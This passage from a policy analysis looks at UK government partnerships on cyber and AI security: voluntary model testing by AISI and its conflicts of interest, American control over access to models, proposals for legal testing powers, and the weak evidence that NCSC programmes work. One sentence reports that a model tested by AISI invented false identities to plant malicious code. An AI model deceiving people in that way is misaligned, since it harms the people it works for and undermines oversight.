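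Some joint programmes would change companies' incentives to upgrade. If the government supplied tools and staff that cut the company's bill to £0.5 million, upgrading would leave the company slightly better off. Even if that help cost the taxpayer £1 million, it would be good value for a £6 million benefit. This is probably the best economic argument for a programme like Cyber Shield, but it holds only if the government pays a substantial share of the operators' costs.

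A fine could also work. Suppose a regulator fined the company only if an attack succeeded and the upgrade was missing. If the directors were certain they would be fined in that case, any fine above £9 million would make the upgrade worthwhile, which is well within the £17 million maximum in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. But if they thought they had only an even chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed £18 million, which is more than the Bill allows for all but the largest companies.

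Carr concludes that a partnership needs either shared interests or rules, and that the one she examines had "neither shared interests nor rules in sufficient quantity". She doesn't claim that regulation is necessarily the answer, but suggests that governments might at least say "relationship" instead of "partnership".

Her article is ten years old, and British energy and water companies have had security duties since 2018, so her description fits them less well than it did. It fits frontier developers better, because they have made many promises but have few legal duties. Their interests may be closer to the government's than a water company's are, since a developer whose model helped to shut down a hospital would lose customers and prompt regulation around the world. But the developer wouldn't bear most of the hospital's losses.

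Sharing information takes fewer resources than other joint work, but Carr shows why it often disappoints. A company may not know at first whether it has a technical fault or an intruder. Security firms sell what they know, so they have a reason not to share it freely. Officials can't pass secrets to people without clearance, and people with clearance may be unable to act on a secret warning without revealing it. Her interviewees in industry said that people shared most with colleagues they knew well. That supports secondments such as Industry 100, although the trust may be lost when the person changes jobs.

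### Speed, money and scarce people

Supporters say that joint work is faster than making law, and recent events support this. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies building the most powerful models. By October 2026 the government hadn't introduced it. Over the same period, AISI tested several generations of those models.

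The claim that joint work is better than procurement is harder to defend. GC3 bought the use of commercial models and has far more public results than LASR, which is a partnership. That may be due more to GC3's narrower task than to the form of the agreement. Joint programmes that rely on voluntary arrangements can also end as quickly as they were set up.

Sharing costs is a better argument for joint programmes, because many organisations can use the same finding. Suppose 200 companies use one remote-access program, and each would spend £5,000 looking for flaws in it. Together they would spend £1 million and mostly find the same flaws. One thorough search would cost £50,000, but no company has a reason to pay for the other 199. A joint programme can pay for the search on behalf of them all.

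Every new partnership takes specialists away from some of their other work, though announcements rarely mention this. An engineer who spends a day at the NCSC, for example, isn't at the bank that employs them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting excellent technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, and call them its most critical asset. They warn against overstretching these staff, for instance by having AISI fund other people's research or lead AI adoption across the public sector.

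### Testing on the companies' terms

AISI needs access to each developer's next model, and the developer can refuse, so AISI has a reason not to embarrass the company. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and the company disagree about safety.

MPs were worried about the institute's access to AI models long before the White House became involved. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee raised concerns about reports that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, even though the companies had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley summit.

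There is no public evidence that AISI has softened its findings. It reported that GPT-6 Astra invented false identities to plant malicious code, which was probably unwelcome to OpenAI. But some alarming results are also good publicity. If AISI says a company's model is the best hacker it has tested, customers will infer that the model is good at other things too. The company may therefore mind that finding less than one that its safeguards are easy to break. Most of the public detail about weak safeguards has come from the companies, so it would be hardest to detect any reluctance by AISI to criticise safeguards.

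The best reply is that developers need AISI too. It gives them free expert testing, and a company that refuses may look as if it has something to hide. This gives AISI some power as long as refusing is the company's own choice. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI could point to a request from their own government, so refusing did little harm to their reputations.

### Selling to the government that tests you

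The memorandums of understanding cover both security and sales. IT Pro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* describes plans to use Anthropic's Claude assistant in public services, continue work with AISI and collaborate on securing the supply chain for advanced AI. Google DeepMind's memorandum has a similar mix. A minister who is counting on the new services has a reason to avoid upsetting the company over the tests.

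A 2024 report by the Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains undue influence over the officials who are supposed to oversee it. AISI isn't a regulator, but it advises the ministers who will decide whether to create one.

Combining the two subjects could help the government if it used its buying power. If departments refused to buy any frontier model that AISI hadn't tested, every developer that wanted public contracts would have a commercial reason to submit its models. The Google memorandum keeps cooperation and contracts apart, which protects rival bidders but removes a useful form of pressure on developers. A testing rule that applied equally to all bidders would be just as fair to them.

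The credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the AI Biosecurity Lab raise a milder version of the problem. The lab is independent, so AISI's testers don't depend on the credits. But ministers have announced up to £200 million of support, and may not want a public quarrel with the donors while some of it has yet to arrive. The lab's scientists will also build their methods around the donors' models. If they used £20 million of credits a year, the lab would have to find that much in cash when the credits ran out, or rebuild its methods around something cheaper. It could reduce this risk by spending some of its £100 million of public money on rival models from the start.

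Individuals can have conflicts of interest too. In her House of Commons letter about Matt Clifford's role at Anthropic, Onwurah asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal, which means withdrawing from particular decisions. Recusal works well for occasional conflicts, but it is less convincing for Clifford, who chairs a research agency that funds a lot of AI work and might have to withdraw often. A compulsory gap between public and private jobs would separate the roles more clearly, but it could put off the specialists that government most wants to hire.

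### Palantir and Google Cloud

The Ministry of Defence made two much larger agreements with American companies in September 2025. Google Cloud won a £400 million contract for a "sovereign" cloud, which runs Google's technology on British soil, cut off from the public internet. Palantir, a data-analysis software company, agreed a "strategic partnership" with the ministry. Palantir said it would invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, and it and the ministry would look for military work worth up to £750 million over five years. Palantir also offered to mentor small British firms and help them enter the American market.

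Both Palantir figures are upper limits, and the £750 million wasn't a contract. But in December 2025 the ministry gave the company a three-year contract worth about £240 million without an open competition. The partnership may not have led to that award, because the ministry already used Palantir's software and replacing it would have been expensive. Even so, a rival could reasonably question whether it had a fair chance against a supplier that was already the ministry's strategic partner.

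One argument against joint programmes is that large firms crowd out small ones. The Lords committee was concerned that, without open competition, a few companies could quickly consolidate control of the market. The counterargument is that some jobs are too big for a start-up. No small British firm could have built a cloud for secret military data on Google's scale, so none lost that work to Google. Data analysis is easier to divide, and a ministry could give more firms a chance by buying it in smaller pieces.

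The government sets aside some money for smaller suppliers. Besides Cyber Shield's £25 million challenge fund, Stan lists £60 million for a scheme through which the government's Sovereign AI programme buys research and development. The total of £85 million is about 13% of the combined value of the Google contract and the later Palantir one, though the comparison is rough because the money covers different work and periods.

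Cavanaugh and Camilleri think British firms have a better opportunity in testing AI for other organisations. AISI already gives away Inspect, its testing software, which lowers the cost of starting such a business. They propose that AISI help set the requirements for sensitive uses, and that the national accreditation service certify firms that meet them. A small British tester would have one clear advantage over Google, because an operator checking an American model needs a tester that doesn't sell that model.

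The "sovereign" cloud agreement reduces the ministry's dependence on an American company without ending it. Cutting Google's cloud off from the internet makes it much harder for anyone abroad to read the data or switch the system off, but the ministry will still need software updates and specialist help from Google.

### Secrecy

Joint programmes need some secrecy because publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it would help attackers, and companies won't show AISI their safeguards if it publishes the details. The objection is that secrecy also hides mistakes, favours and programmes that achieve nothing. Parliament can't easily tell when secrecy is justified and when it is hiding these problems, and in the summer the Business and Trade Committee had trouble even getting a meeting with AISI.

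Parliamentary scrutiny improved in October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a hearing on 13 October at which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. MPs put their evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind and asked how the companies worked with AISI. AISI then appeared alongside senior officials. This was real scrutiny, but it depended on former employees who were willing to speak in public.

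Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees GCHQ and can see classified material. AISI isn't an intelligence agency, so neither that committee nor the ordinary select committees are well placed to oversee its confidential dealings with companies. AISI could modestly improve oversight by publishing, after a six-month delay, a list of the models it had requested, when each one arrived and how many serious findings the developer had still to fix. This would help MPs know what to ask about while revealing little to attackers.

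### When Washington decides

AISI's loss of access in September was part of a wider American policy. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the September request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and adds that the US government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and that the government had the authority to do this "because they're American companies".

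That reasoning isn't hostile to Britain, and a British government that controlled the models might do much the same. But it means a close ally can come second. Burnham had met Trump at the United Nations two days before the request became public, so good relations between leaders evidently weren't enough to prevent it. The American government later changed its mind and gave developers permission to share models with AISI, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It could presumably withdraw that permission.

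If Britain cancelled all its joint programmes, its companies would still use American models and its officials would know less about them. The programmes did not create this dependence, but they can deepen it when a public laboratory or a ministry builds its work around one supplier.

Ministers' other reply is to work with "middle powers", countries with some influence over AI but no frontier industry to match America's or China's. In ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, named France, Germany and Canada. According to the article, five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power.

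Two agreements with other countries' institutes followed. In May, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* announced a memorandum on sharing research and information about frontier models, and possibly exchanging staff. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published two days after reports that AISI's access was returning, covers setting common standards, exchanging sensitive information and perhaps coordinating tests.

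Joint programmes can help countries learn more from the same number of specialists, for example if AISI tests how well a model hacks while Canada tests its safeguards. But neither country has any authority over OpenAI or Anthropic, so a joint programme can't give either country access to a model that Washington has told its developer to withhold. Some of the sensitive information will also pass through Five Eyes channels, which include the United States.

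A group of countries would have more power if it bargained as a market. Britain, France, Germany and Canada have about 260 million people, and developers would find it expensive to ignore them all. The four could agree not to allow the sale of a model until one of their institutes had tested it. Neither of the 2026 announcements mentions such an agreement, and France and Germany would have to act within EU law. Kendall stressed that working with these countries shouldn't weaken the relationship with the United States. That is understandable, but a group that won't risk annoying the US government can't offer much protection against that government's decisions.

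Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a less confrontational role for AISI as an "honest broker" on technical questions, such as how to verify what a developer is doing. They think it could do this because it belongs to neither AI superpower. The role would make AISI useful even to governments that don't trust each other, and wouldn't require early access to every model.

### Should AISI have legal powers?

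The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites reports of a draft government bill that would have made companies' voluntary commitments binding and moved AISI to arm's length from ministers. No such bill reached Parliament. According to Rough, ministers gained some power to make AI safety regulations under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but hadn't used it by October.

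The summer's incidents with AI agents and the September pause revived the idea. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain. Breese reported that the government was still divided, and Narayan argued on 12 October that no country could deal with the problem alone. In its November report, the Commons committee supported binding rules.

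The factory inspectorate of 1833, which Narayan held up as a model, may support the critics' case, because the first inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, whereas AISI researchers need an invitation.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed compulsory testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued on the BBC that the United States and China dominate frontier development, so Britain could lose access to the newest models if it legislated alone. The headline of *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his conclusion.

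The main options differ in what would happen after a refusal:

| Option | If a developer refuses AISI a model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep access voluntary | AISI can complain or try to persuade | Ministers may have to rely on the company's own tests |
| Make existing promises binding | The government can go to court | The promises give no deadlines or minimum testing time |
| Require access before a British release | The company can't lawfully offer the model in Britain | Britain may get models late, or not at all |
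| Create a regulator that can stop a release | The regulator can act on its own judgement of the danger | It would compete with AISI and the companies for the same specialists |

Reynolds is right that a country can lose access by asking for too much, but he overstates his case. The EU has passed binding rules for general-purpose models, which shows that one jurisdiction can legislate, though the EU has a much larger market to bargain with than the UK. The Trump administration has also moved towards requirements. According to The Straits Times, its AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Developers already let AISI test their models voluntarily, so a law requiring the same thing shouldn't add much to their burden.

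If the American government forbade what British law requires, a developer would probably delay its British release until Washington agreed. In September that would have meant a wait of up to 17 days. A longer ban would hurt more, and ministers would face pressure to waive the test.

A duty linked to British releases would also miss some of the most important models. It wouldn't have applied when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, because Anthropic had offered the model only to a group of American organisations. The duty would be more useful for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached the public a few days after AISI tested it.

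Legal powers could also make companies more guarded. Companies may show AISI embarrassing details partly because it can't punish them. British aviation deals with this problem by separating investigation from regulation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can require people to give it evidence, but its job is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. The Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines. Parliament could divide the work similarly for AI, giving AISI a right to see models before their British release and leaving penalties to a separate regulator. Companies might still volunteer less than they do now, so the Act would have to say clearly what AISI could pass on to the regulator.

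## Does collaboration make the country harder to attack?

Some of the NCSC's work with firms almost certainly stops attacks, but nobody has shown that it has made the country as a whole harder to attack. Official figures are mostly counts of warnings sent, websites blocked and participants. The best experiments come from abroad and suggest that a clear warning leads a modest share of organisations to fix problems they would otherwise have left alone.

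### What would count as evidence

If a joint programme works, fewer attacks should succeed, defenders should notice intruders sooner, or victims should recover faster. A programme may do only one of these. For example, Cyber Essentials should mainly reduce the number of successful attacks, while a warning service should mostly speed up detection.

Any improvement also has to be compared with what would have happened anyway. Suppose the water companies in a scheme cut the time they take to spot an intruder from 20 days to five, while similar companies outside it went from 20 days to eight, perhaps because everyone bought better monitoring software. The scheme then accounts for only about three days of the 15-day improvement.

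Cyber security makes such comparisons unusually hard. Many victims never find out when an intruder arrived, some never notice at all, and a company that fends off an attack may keep no record of it. The government also can't ethically withhold warnings of a live break-in from half the victims for comparison. But it could vary the wording of the warnings, follow up half of them by telephone, or choose at random who gets a new service first when introducing it in stages.

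### Secondments, warnings and blocked websites

Staff on Industry 100 secondments spend between one day a week and one day a month at the NCSC, according to ITPro's *Inside the NCSC’s plan to create a national threat tracking A-Team*. An engineer from a bank might help write advice that a bank could follow, or tell the agency's analysts which of their warnings arrive too late to use. When ITPro wrote about the scheme, 87 organisations were filling 127 placements.

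The Cyber League is a looser group in which NCSC analysts and outside specialists discuss the threats they are tracking. The NCSC expected most members to come through Industry 100, but others with useful experience can join even if they have little time. A security company may see an attacker's first attempts on its customers weeks before anyone reports a break-in, and the NCSC may know who the attacker works for.

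The attacks these two schemes prevent would be very hard to measure. A secondee's best contribution could be one sentence of guidance that thousands of firms read, and no record would connect it to an attack that failed. The number of placements shows that companies find the scheme worth an employee's time. This is mild evidence in its favour, though companies may value the contacts more than the effect on national security.

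Early Warning should be easier to evaluate. An organisation registers its internet addresses and domain names, and the NCSC checks them against data on malicious activity and alerts the organisation if something matches. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service alerted 8,500 organisations to a suspected compromise in the year to August 2026. Over the same period, the NCSC's incident team supported victims in 337 cases.

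Alerts went to about 25 organisations for every incident that needed the team's help. They may have stopped thousands of small problems from growing into big ones, or most of them may have concerned minor infections that would have come to nothing. To show which is true, the NCSC would have to say how many recipients confirmed a break-in, how long the intruders had been there and how quickly the organisation removed them.

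Active Cyber Defence is a set of largely automated services that the NCSC has run since about 2016 to deal with common attacks in bulk. In one of them, Takedown, a private company called Netcraft finds fraudulent websites and gets the hosting firms to remove them. Another stops public-sector computers from connecting to known malicious sites. Share and Defend gives similar protection to customers of internet providers.

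This programme has published more direct evidence of its effect. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, reported in *Active Cyber Defence – One Year On* (2018) that Britain's share of the world's phishing sites, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, fell from more than 5% in mid-2016 to just over 3% by late 2017. Phishing was growing worldwide at the time, so using the rest of the world as a crude comparison group, something specific to Britain had evidently changed. But the figure only measures where sites were hosted, and sites hosted abroad can fool people in Britain just as easily.

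Levy also reported that sites imitating the British government typically stayed online for about ten hours, down from 42. This is more persuasive evidence, because the NCSC was directly getting the sites removed and each one had much less time to collect passwords. It still doesn't show how many people escaped fraud, since most victims of a phishing email may click within the first few hours.

Commenting on the 2025 annual review, Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI noted that the NCSC was paying for research into which interventions work and exploring a second phase of Active Cyber Defence. If the agency publishes that research, it could be more useful than another year of totals.

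### Are certified firms really 92% safer?

DSIT (2026) told businesses in its May newsletter that the steps in the Cyber Resilience Pledge are "proven to reduce risk". Signatories must require their suppliers to have Cyber Essentials certificates. In support of Cyber Essentials, ministers usually say that organisations with the certificate are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance than those without it.

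The figure may be affected by selection, because it compares companies that chose to certify with companies that chose not to. Those that certify may already back up their data, train their staff and employ someone to handle security, in which case they would make fewer claims even without a certificate.

An invented example shows how far selection could inflate the figure. Suppose there are 8,000 insured firms, half of them certified. Without a certificate, 1% of careful firms and 10% of less careful firms make a claim each year. The certificate halves the risk for both kinds, but careful firms are much more likely to get one.

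| Invented numbers | Certified firms | Their claims | Uncertified firms | Their claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3,800 | 19 | 400 | 4 |
| Less careful | 200 | 10 | 3,600 | 360 |
| All | 4,000 | 29 | 4,000 | 364 |

The certified firms make 29 claims, 92% fewer than the 364 made by the others, but the certificate prevents only half of the claims that certified firms would otherwise make. If it prevented none, the certified firms would make 58 claims, still 84% fewer than the others.

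Real firms probably don't sort themselves this neatly, so the true effect of Cyber Essentials could be well above 50%. The example shows only that a raw difference of 92% is compatible with a wide range of effects. The government doesn't appear to have published an adjusted figure.

The insurance data may have another problem. Small British organisations that certify fully are entitled to a basic cyber insurance policy. An organisation that receives a policy automatically may forget about it, or not think a small loss worth claiming for, whereas a firm that shopped around for cover will remember having it. If the 92% includes these automatic policies, some of the gap is unrelated to security.

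Selection can also bias comparisons the other way, making security measures look less effective than they are. The government requires Cyber Essentials for some of its contracts, and a company that handles government data may attract more attackers than one that doesn't. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *Quantifying Cyber Risk*, reviewed empirical research on cyber losses and security measures and found that simple comparisons can make security spending look harmful, because organisations facing more danger spend more. In studies that account for how threatened and exposed an organisation is, better security is associated with fewer break-ins.

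Another kind of study avoids selection bias by comparing the same networks with and without the controls. In *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, Such, Ciholas and colleagues (2019) assessed small companies' networks against 200 known flaws that an attacker could exploit over the internet with widely available tools. They judged that the Cyber Essentials controls would stop or reduce the danger from almost all of them. This is good evidence that the controls are suited to dealing with such flaws, but it assumes that firms apply them properly and maintain them, and it counts flaws rather than attacks. It also provides little evidence about cases where an employee gives a password to a convincing caller.

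The NCSC's own incident data make it plausible that Cyber Essentials has a sizeable effect. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four routes: a flaw in an internet-facing system, phishing, misuse of a genuine account, or a remote access service. Cyber Essentials requires prompt updates and tighter control of accounts, so it should close off at least some of these routes.

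No published study seems to have matched certified firms with similar uncertified ones and tracked successful attacks on both. An even better test, and a fairly inexpensive one, would be to offer small firms free certification, choose by lottery if too many apply, and compare incidents at the winning and losing firms two years later. Some losing firms would pay for certification themselves, but the comparison would still be much fairer than the one behind the 92% figure.

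### What experiments on warnings have found

Researchers abroad have run the kind of test that Early Warning lacks. In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) randomly chose whether to send a detailed report, a brief report or no report about each website that was infecting visitors' computers. After 16 days, 62% of the sites with detailed reports were clean, compared with 45% of those with no report, and brief reports worked no better than sending none.

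Without the group that received no reports, the researchers might have credited their reports with cleaning up 62% of the sites. The reports actually raised the cleanup rate by 17 percentage points. Some official results lack such a comparison. The American cyber security agency CISA sent 1,754 warnings in 2023 about devices open to ransomware and counted 49% as leading to a repair or some other protection. Some of those owners would have acted anyway, but without a comparison group it's impossible to say how many.

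Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, ran a larger experiment on several kinds of problem, including industrial control systems that anyone could reach over the internet. Writing directly to whoever was responsible and explaining the problem in detail worked best. It persuaded an extra 11% of contacts to deal with the problem, compared with a group that received no message, though most of the people who got the message still did nothing.

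If Early Warning had the same effect, about 900 of the 8,500 organisations it alerted would have acted because of the alert. The number could well be higher, because these organisations signed up for the service and a suspected break-in is more alarming than a badly configured firewall. Even 900 would be a very good result for a free, mostly automatic service, though it would also mean that most alerts made no difference.

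In these experiments, warnings got more sites cleaned up by the sixteenth day. That may be too late, because the NCSC now wants organisations to repair exposed systems within hours.

Companies also share information with each other, but the evidence on this is more mixed. During the pandemic, more than 4,000 volunteers joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to compile a public list of malicious web addresses. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) found that the coalition mostly repackaged information from existing industry sources. Existing systems already covered about 58% of the addresses when the coalition listed them, but only 25% of those connected with the pandemic. The pandemic-related addresses were the reason for the project but made up only a small part of its list.

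This suggests that sharing helps most when members know something that others don't. A water engineer who recognises an odd command sent to a pump adds more to a national scheme than another list of suspicious addresses does. That supports the idea behind the Cyber League, whose members bring experience from their own industries. It also suggests that Cyber Shield's agents should share fewer, more specific warnings. Otherwise, operators will mostly receive warnings about threats their security software already detects.

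British researchers have tended to study information sharing by asking practitioners for their opinions. *Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Zibak and Simpson, 2019), for example, examines its perceived benefits and barriers. Such work can help to design a scheme that people will use, but an organisation may be no harder to attack just because its security manager finds a forum useful.

### Serious incidents rose sharply, then fell

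The NCSC's annual count of serious incidents is the most widely quoted measure of the country's cyber security. The NCSC calls an incident "nationally significant" if it is in the top three grades of its scale. TechRadar's *UK is being hit by more cyberattacks than ever before, NCSC warns* gives the 2024 figures, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* gives those for 2025, and Constantin gives the latest.

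| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The number of nationally significant incidents more than doubled in 2025 and then fell by 61%, to below its level before the rise. Neither change proves how strong Britain's defences are. Many people took the rise as proof that they were failing, but by the same reasoning the fall would prove that they had recovered within a year, which few in the NCSC seem to believe. Martin reported that its chief executive, Richard Horne, launched the 2026 figures with a warning of "an unprecedented rise" in incidents to come.

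The NCSC doesn't appear to have explained the fall. It is too large to be chance if incidents happen independently, but they often don't. One flaw in a popular product can produce dozens of victims in a month, so a year with two such flaws looks far worse than a year with none. Staff may also have graded incidents differently, or some victims may have hired private help without contacting the NCSC. Reports rose by 6%, so a general collapse in reporting is unlikely.

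A count of incidents also doesn't measure how much harm each one did. Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from the 2025 attack on it, which the NCSC linked to weak economic growth that quarter. Ten smaller incidents could easily do less damage combined. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports another total, from a lecture by Horne, of more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May 2026. Many of these were probably below the "nationally significant" grades, so the figure doesn't contradict the 80.

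The latest count stops at the end of August, so it leaves out the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC saw in the autumn. It also can't show whether the summer's new models made much difference.

The number of successful attacks could rise steadily even if working with firms helps to prevent them. Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts in one year and 10% succeed, so there are 100 victims. The next year AI makes attacks cheaper and attempts rise to 2,500, but a joint programme cuts the success rate to 6%. The number of victims rises by 50% to 150, but without the programme it would have been 250.

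Better detection also raises the number of recorded incidents. Early Warning alerts organisations to intruders they hadn't noticed, and some of them will then report incidents that would otherwise have gone uncounted. The planned duty to report ransomware will almost certainly raise the official numbers in its first year, whether or not attacks increase.

Jarnecki's reading of the 2025 figures fits this pattern. The number of the most serious incidents below a national emergency had risen by 50%, and he concluded that defences were hardening, but more slowly than the threat was intensifying. But supporters could use this argument to excuse any programme, because they can always say that things would have been worse without it. The experiments on warnings therefore deserve more weight than the national totals, even though their results are modest.

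### The government's own defences

The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found serious weaknesses in government departments' cyber resilience (*Government cyber resilience*, 2025). Departments should be the easiest organisations for the NCSC to help, because they are part of the same state and have no shareholders to satisfy or competitors to hide flaws from.

Its evidence was better than most because it included independent assessments of 58 critical IT systems, which found significant gaps in their defences. Departments were running at least 228 outdated systems in March 2024, and the government didn't know how vulnerable these were to attack. One in three cyber security posts was vacant or held by temporary staff. The auditors examined the state of the defences but didn't test whether any particular NCSC service worked, so a useful service may have been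 helping a department that was still badly protected.

Those findings suggest that departments' main problem was acting on expert advice rather than getting it. They already had the NCSC, but many had nobody to carry out its recommendations and depended on systems that are difficult to repair. A private company with the same problems would probably gain as little from a partnership. The GC3 pilots are more hopeful because the departments involved fixed the critical flaws they found.

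The government largely accepted the diagnosis. In January 2026 it admitted that it couldn't meet its target of protecting all public bodies from known weaknesses by 2030 (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). It set that target before AI models could search for those weaknesses so cheaply, so missing it leaves departments more exposed than the government would have expected.

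The House of Lords National Resilience Committee was harsher in November. Its report *Are we ready?* (2026) covers subjects from medicine supplies to undersea cables, and concludes that the government "appears complacent and the UK is underprepared". The committee complains that most emergency plans deal with one crisis at a time, such as a power cut or a cyber attack, though the two could easily happen together. It also found dozens of resilience committees, strategies and action plans, most of which don't connect with each other.

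The peers weren't evaluating joint programmes, and they based their verdict more on witnesses' evidence than on measurement. But their point about disconnected plans applies well to AI security, where a company may hear from the NCSC, AISI, a regulator and several departments. They also thought voluntary effort wasn't enough. Martin reports that they wanted wider cyber regulation and regulators with the resources to enforce it.

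*Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (UK Parliament, 2026) proposes regular stress testing across sectors and legal duties for the most important businesses. The stress testing is probably the most useful proposal for anyone who wants better evidence. A single failure can spread in unexpected ways. *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reports that in November several British meat suppliers said their fridges had warmed up overnight after hackers targeted software used by supermarkets across Europe. An exercise might have revealed that dependence before the attack.

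Britain's financial regulators already do something like this through CBEST, a scheme in which a bank hires approved security firms to attack it as a real criminal group or hostile state might. Operators in other sectors could take similar tests before and after joining Cyber Shield. If the testers recorded how long each operator took to detect them and restore its services, the government would have direct evidence on two of the outcomes that matter. The tests would have to stay about as hard from year to year, which is difficult because attackers' tools are improving so fast.

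### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The DWP detected an intrusion on the night of Thursday 26 November 2026 and took a range of online services down as a precaution. On the Saturday it confirmed a deliberate attack, which it described as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to its systems. Pylas reports that the NCSC and GC3 were helping it investigate, and that pensions and benefits were still being paid as normal.

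The online service for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, came back on 2 December, six days after the attack. Online services for pensions and for personal independence payment, a disability benefit, were still down that day, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*.

This record is hard to judge. Payments to millions of people continued, which is the result that matters most to them. Part of the disruption came from the department's decision to switch off its services as a defence, which may have prevented something worse. But for days people could not use a service they depend on. Officials have said when they detected the attack but not when it began, so outsiders cannot tell whether they caught the intruder within minutes or after a month.

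The department said it had no evidence of customer data loss, though some of the affected systems held personal data. That is weaker than saying nobody took any data. To establish that, investigators need to go through the logs, and the logs need to be complete. Victims of other attacks have had to revise similar early statements.

The part AI played is even less certain. On 30 November, Burnham pointed to the attack's speed and nature, then said in the same answer, "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". His office was more cautious that day. The work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, told the Commons that the department believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI.

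None of them said what the AI had done. It might have written a convincing email for a human hacker, searched for a flaw, or carried out most of the attack as an agent. These possibilities call for different defences. Martin adds that the government hasn't named a suspect or said which agency made the assessment. Speed alone is fairly weak evidence, because the ordinary automated programs criminals have used for decades are also fast. Investigators may have better evidence that they don't want to publish while the attacker could learn from it.

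Too little is known about the attack to conclude that the government's work on AI security has failed. GC3 hasn't said whether its pilots covered any of the DWP's code. No published account names a company whose product failed or whose warning the department missed. An attack on one department also can't show how many attacks on others failed in the same week.

Once the department has repaired its systems, investigators could tell Parliament, without helping attackers, when the break-in happened, what first raised the alarm and whether a fix for the weakness already existed. If an NCSC alert had gone unread for a month, the department would need more staff to act on alerts. If the attacker used a previously unknown flaw, faster updates wouldn't have kept them out, and the department would have to look harder at how quickly it can detect intruders.
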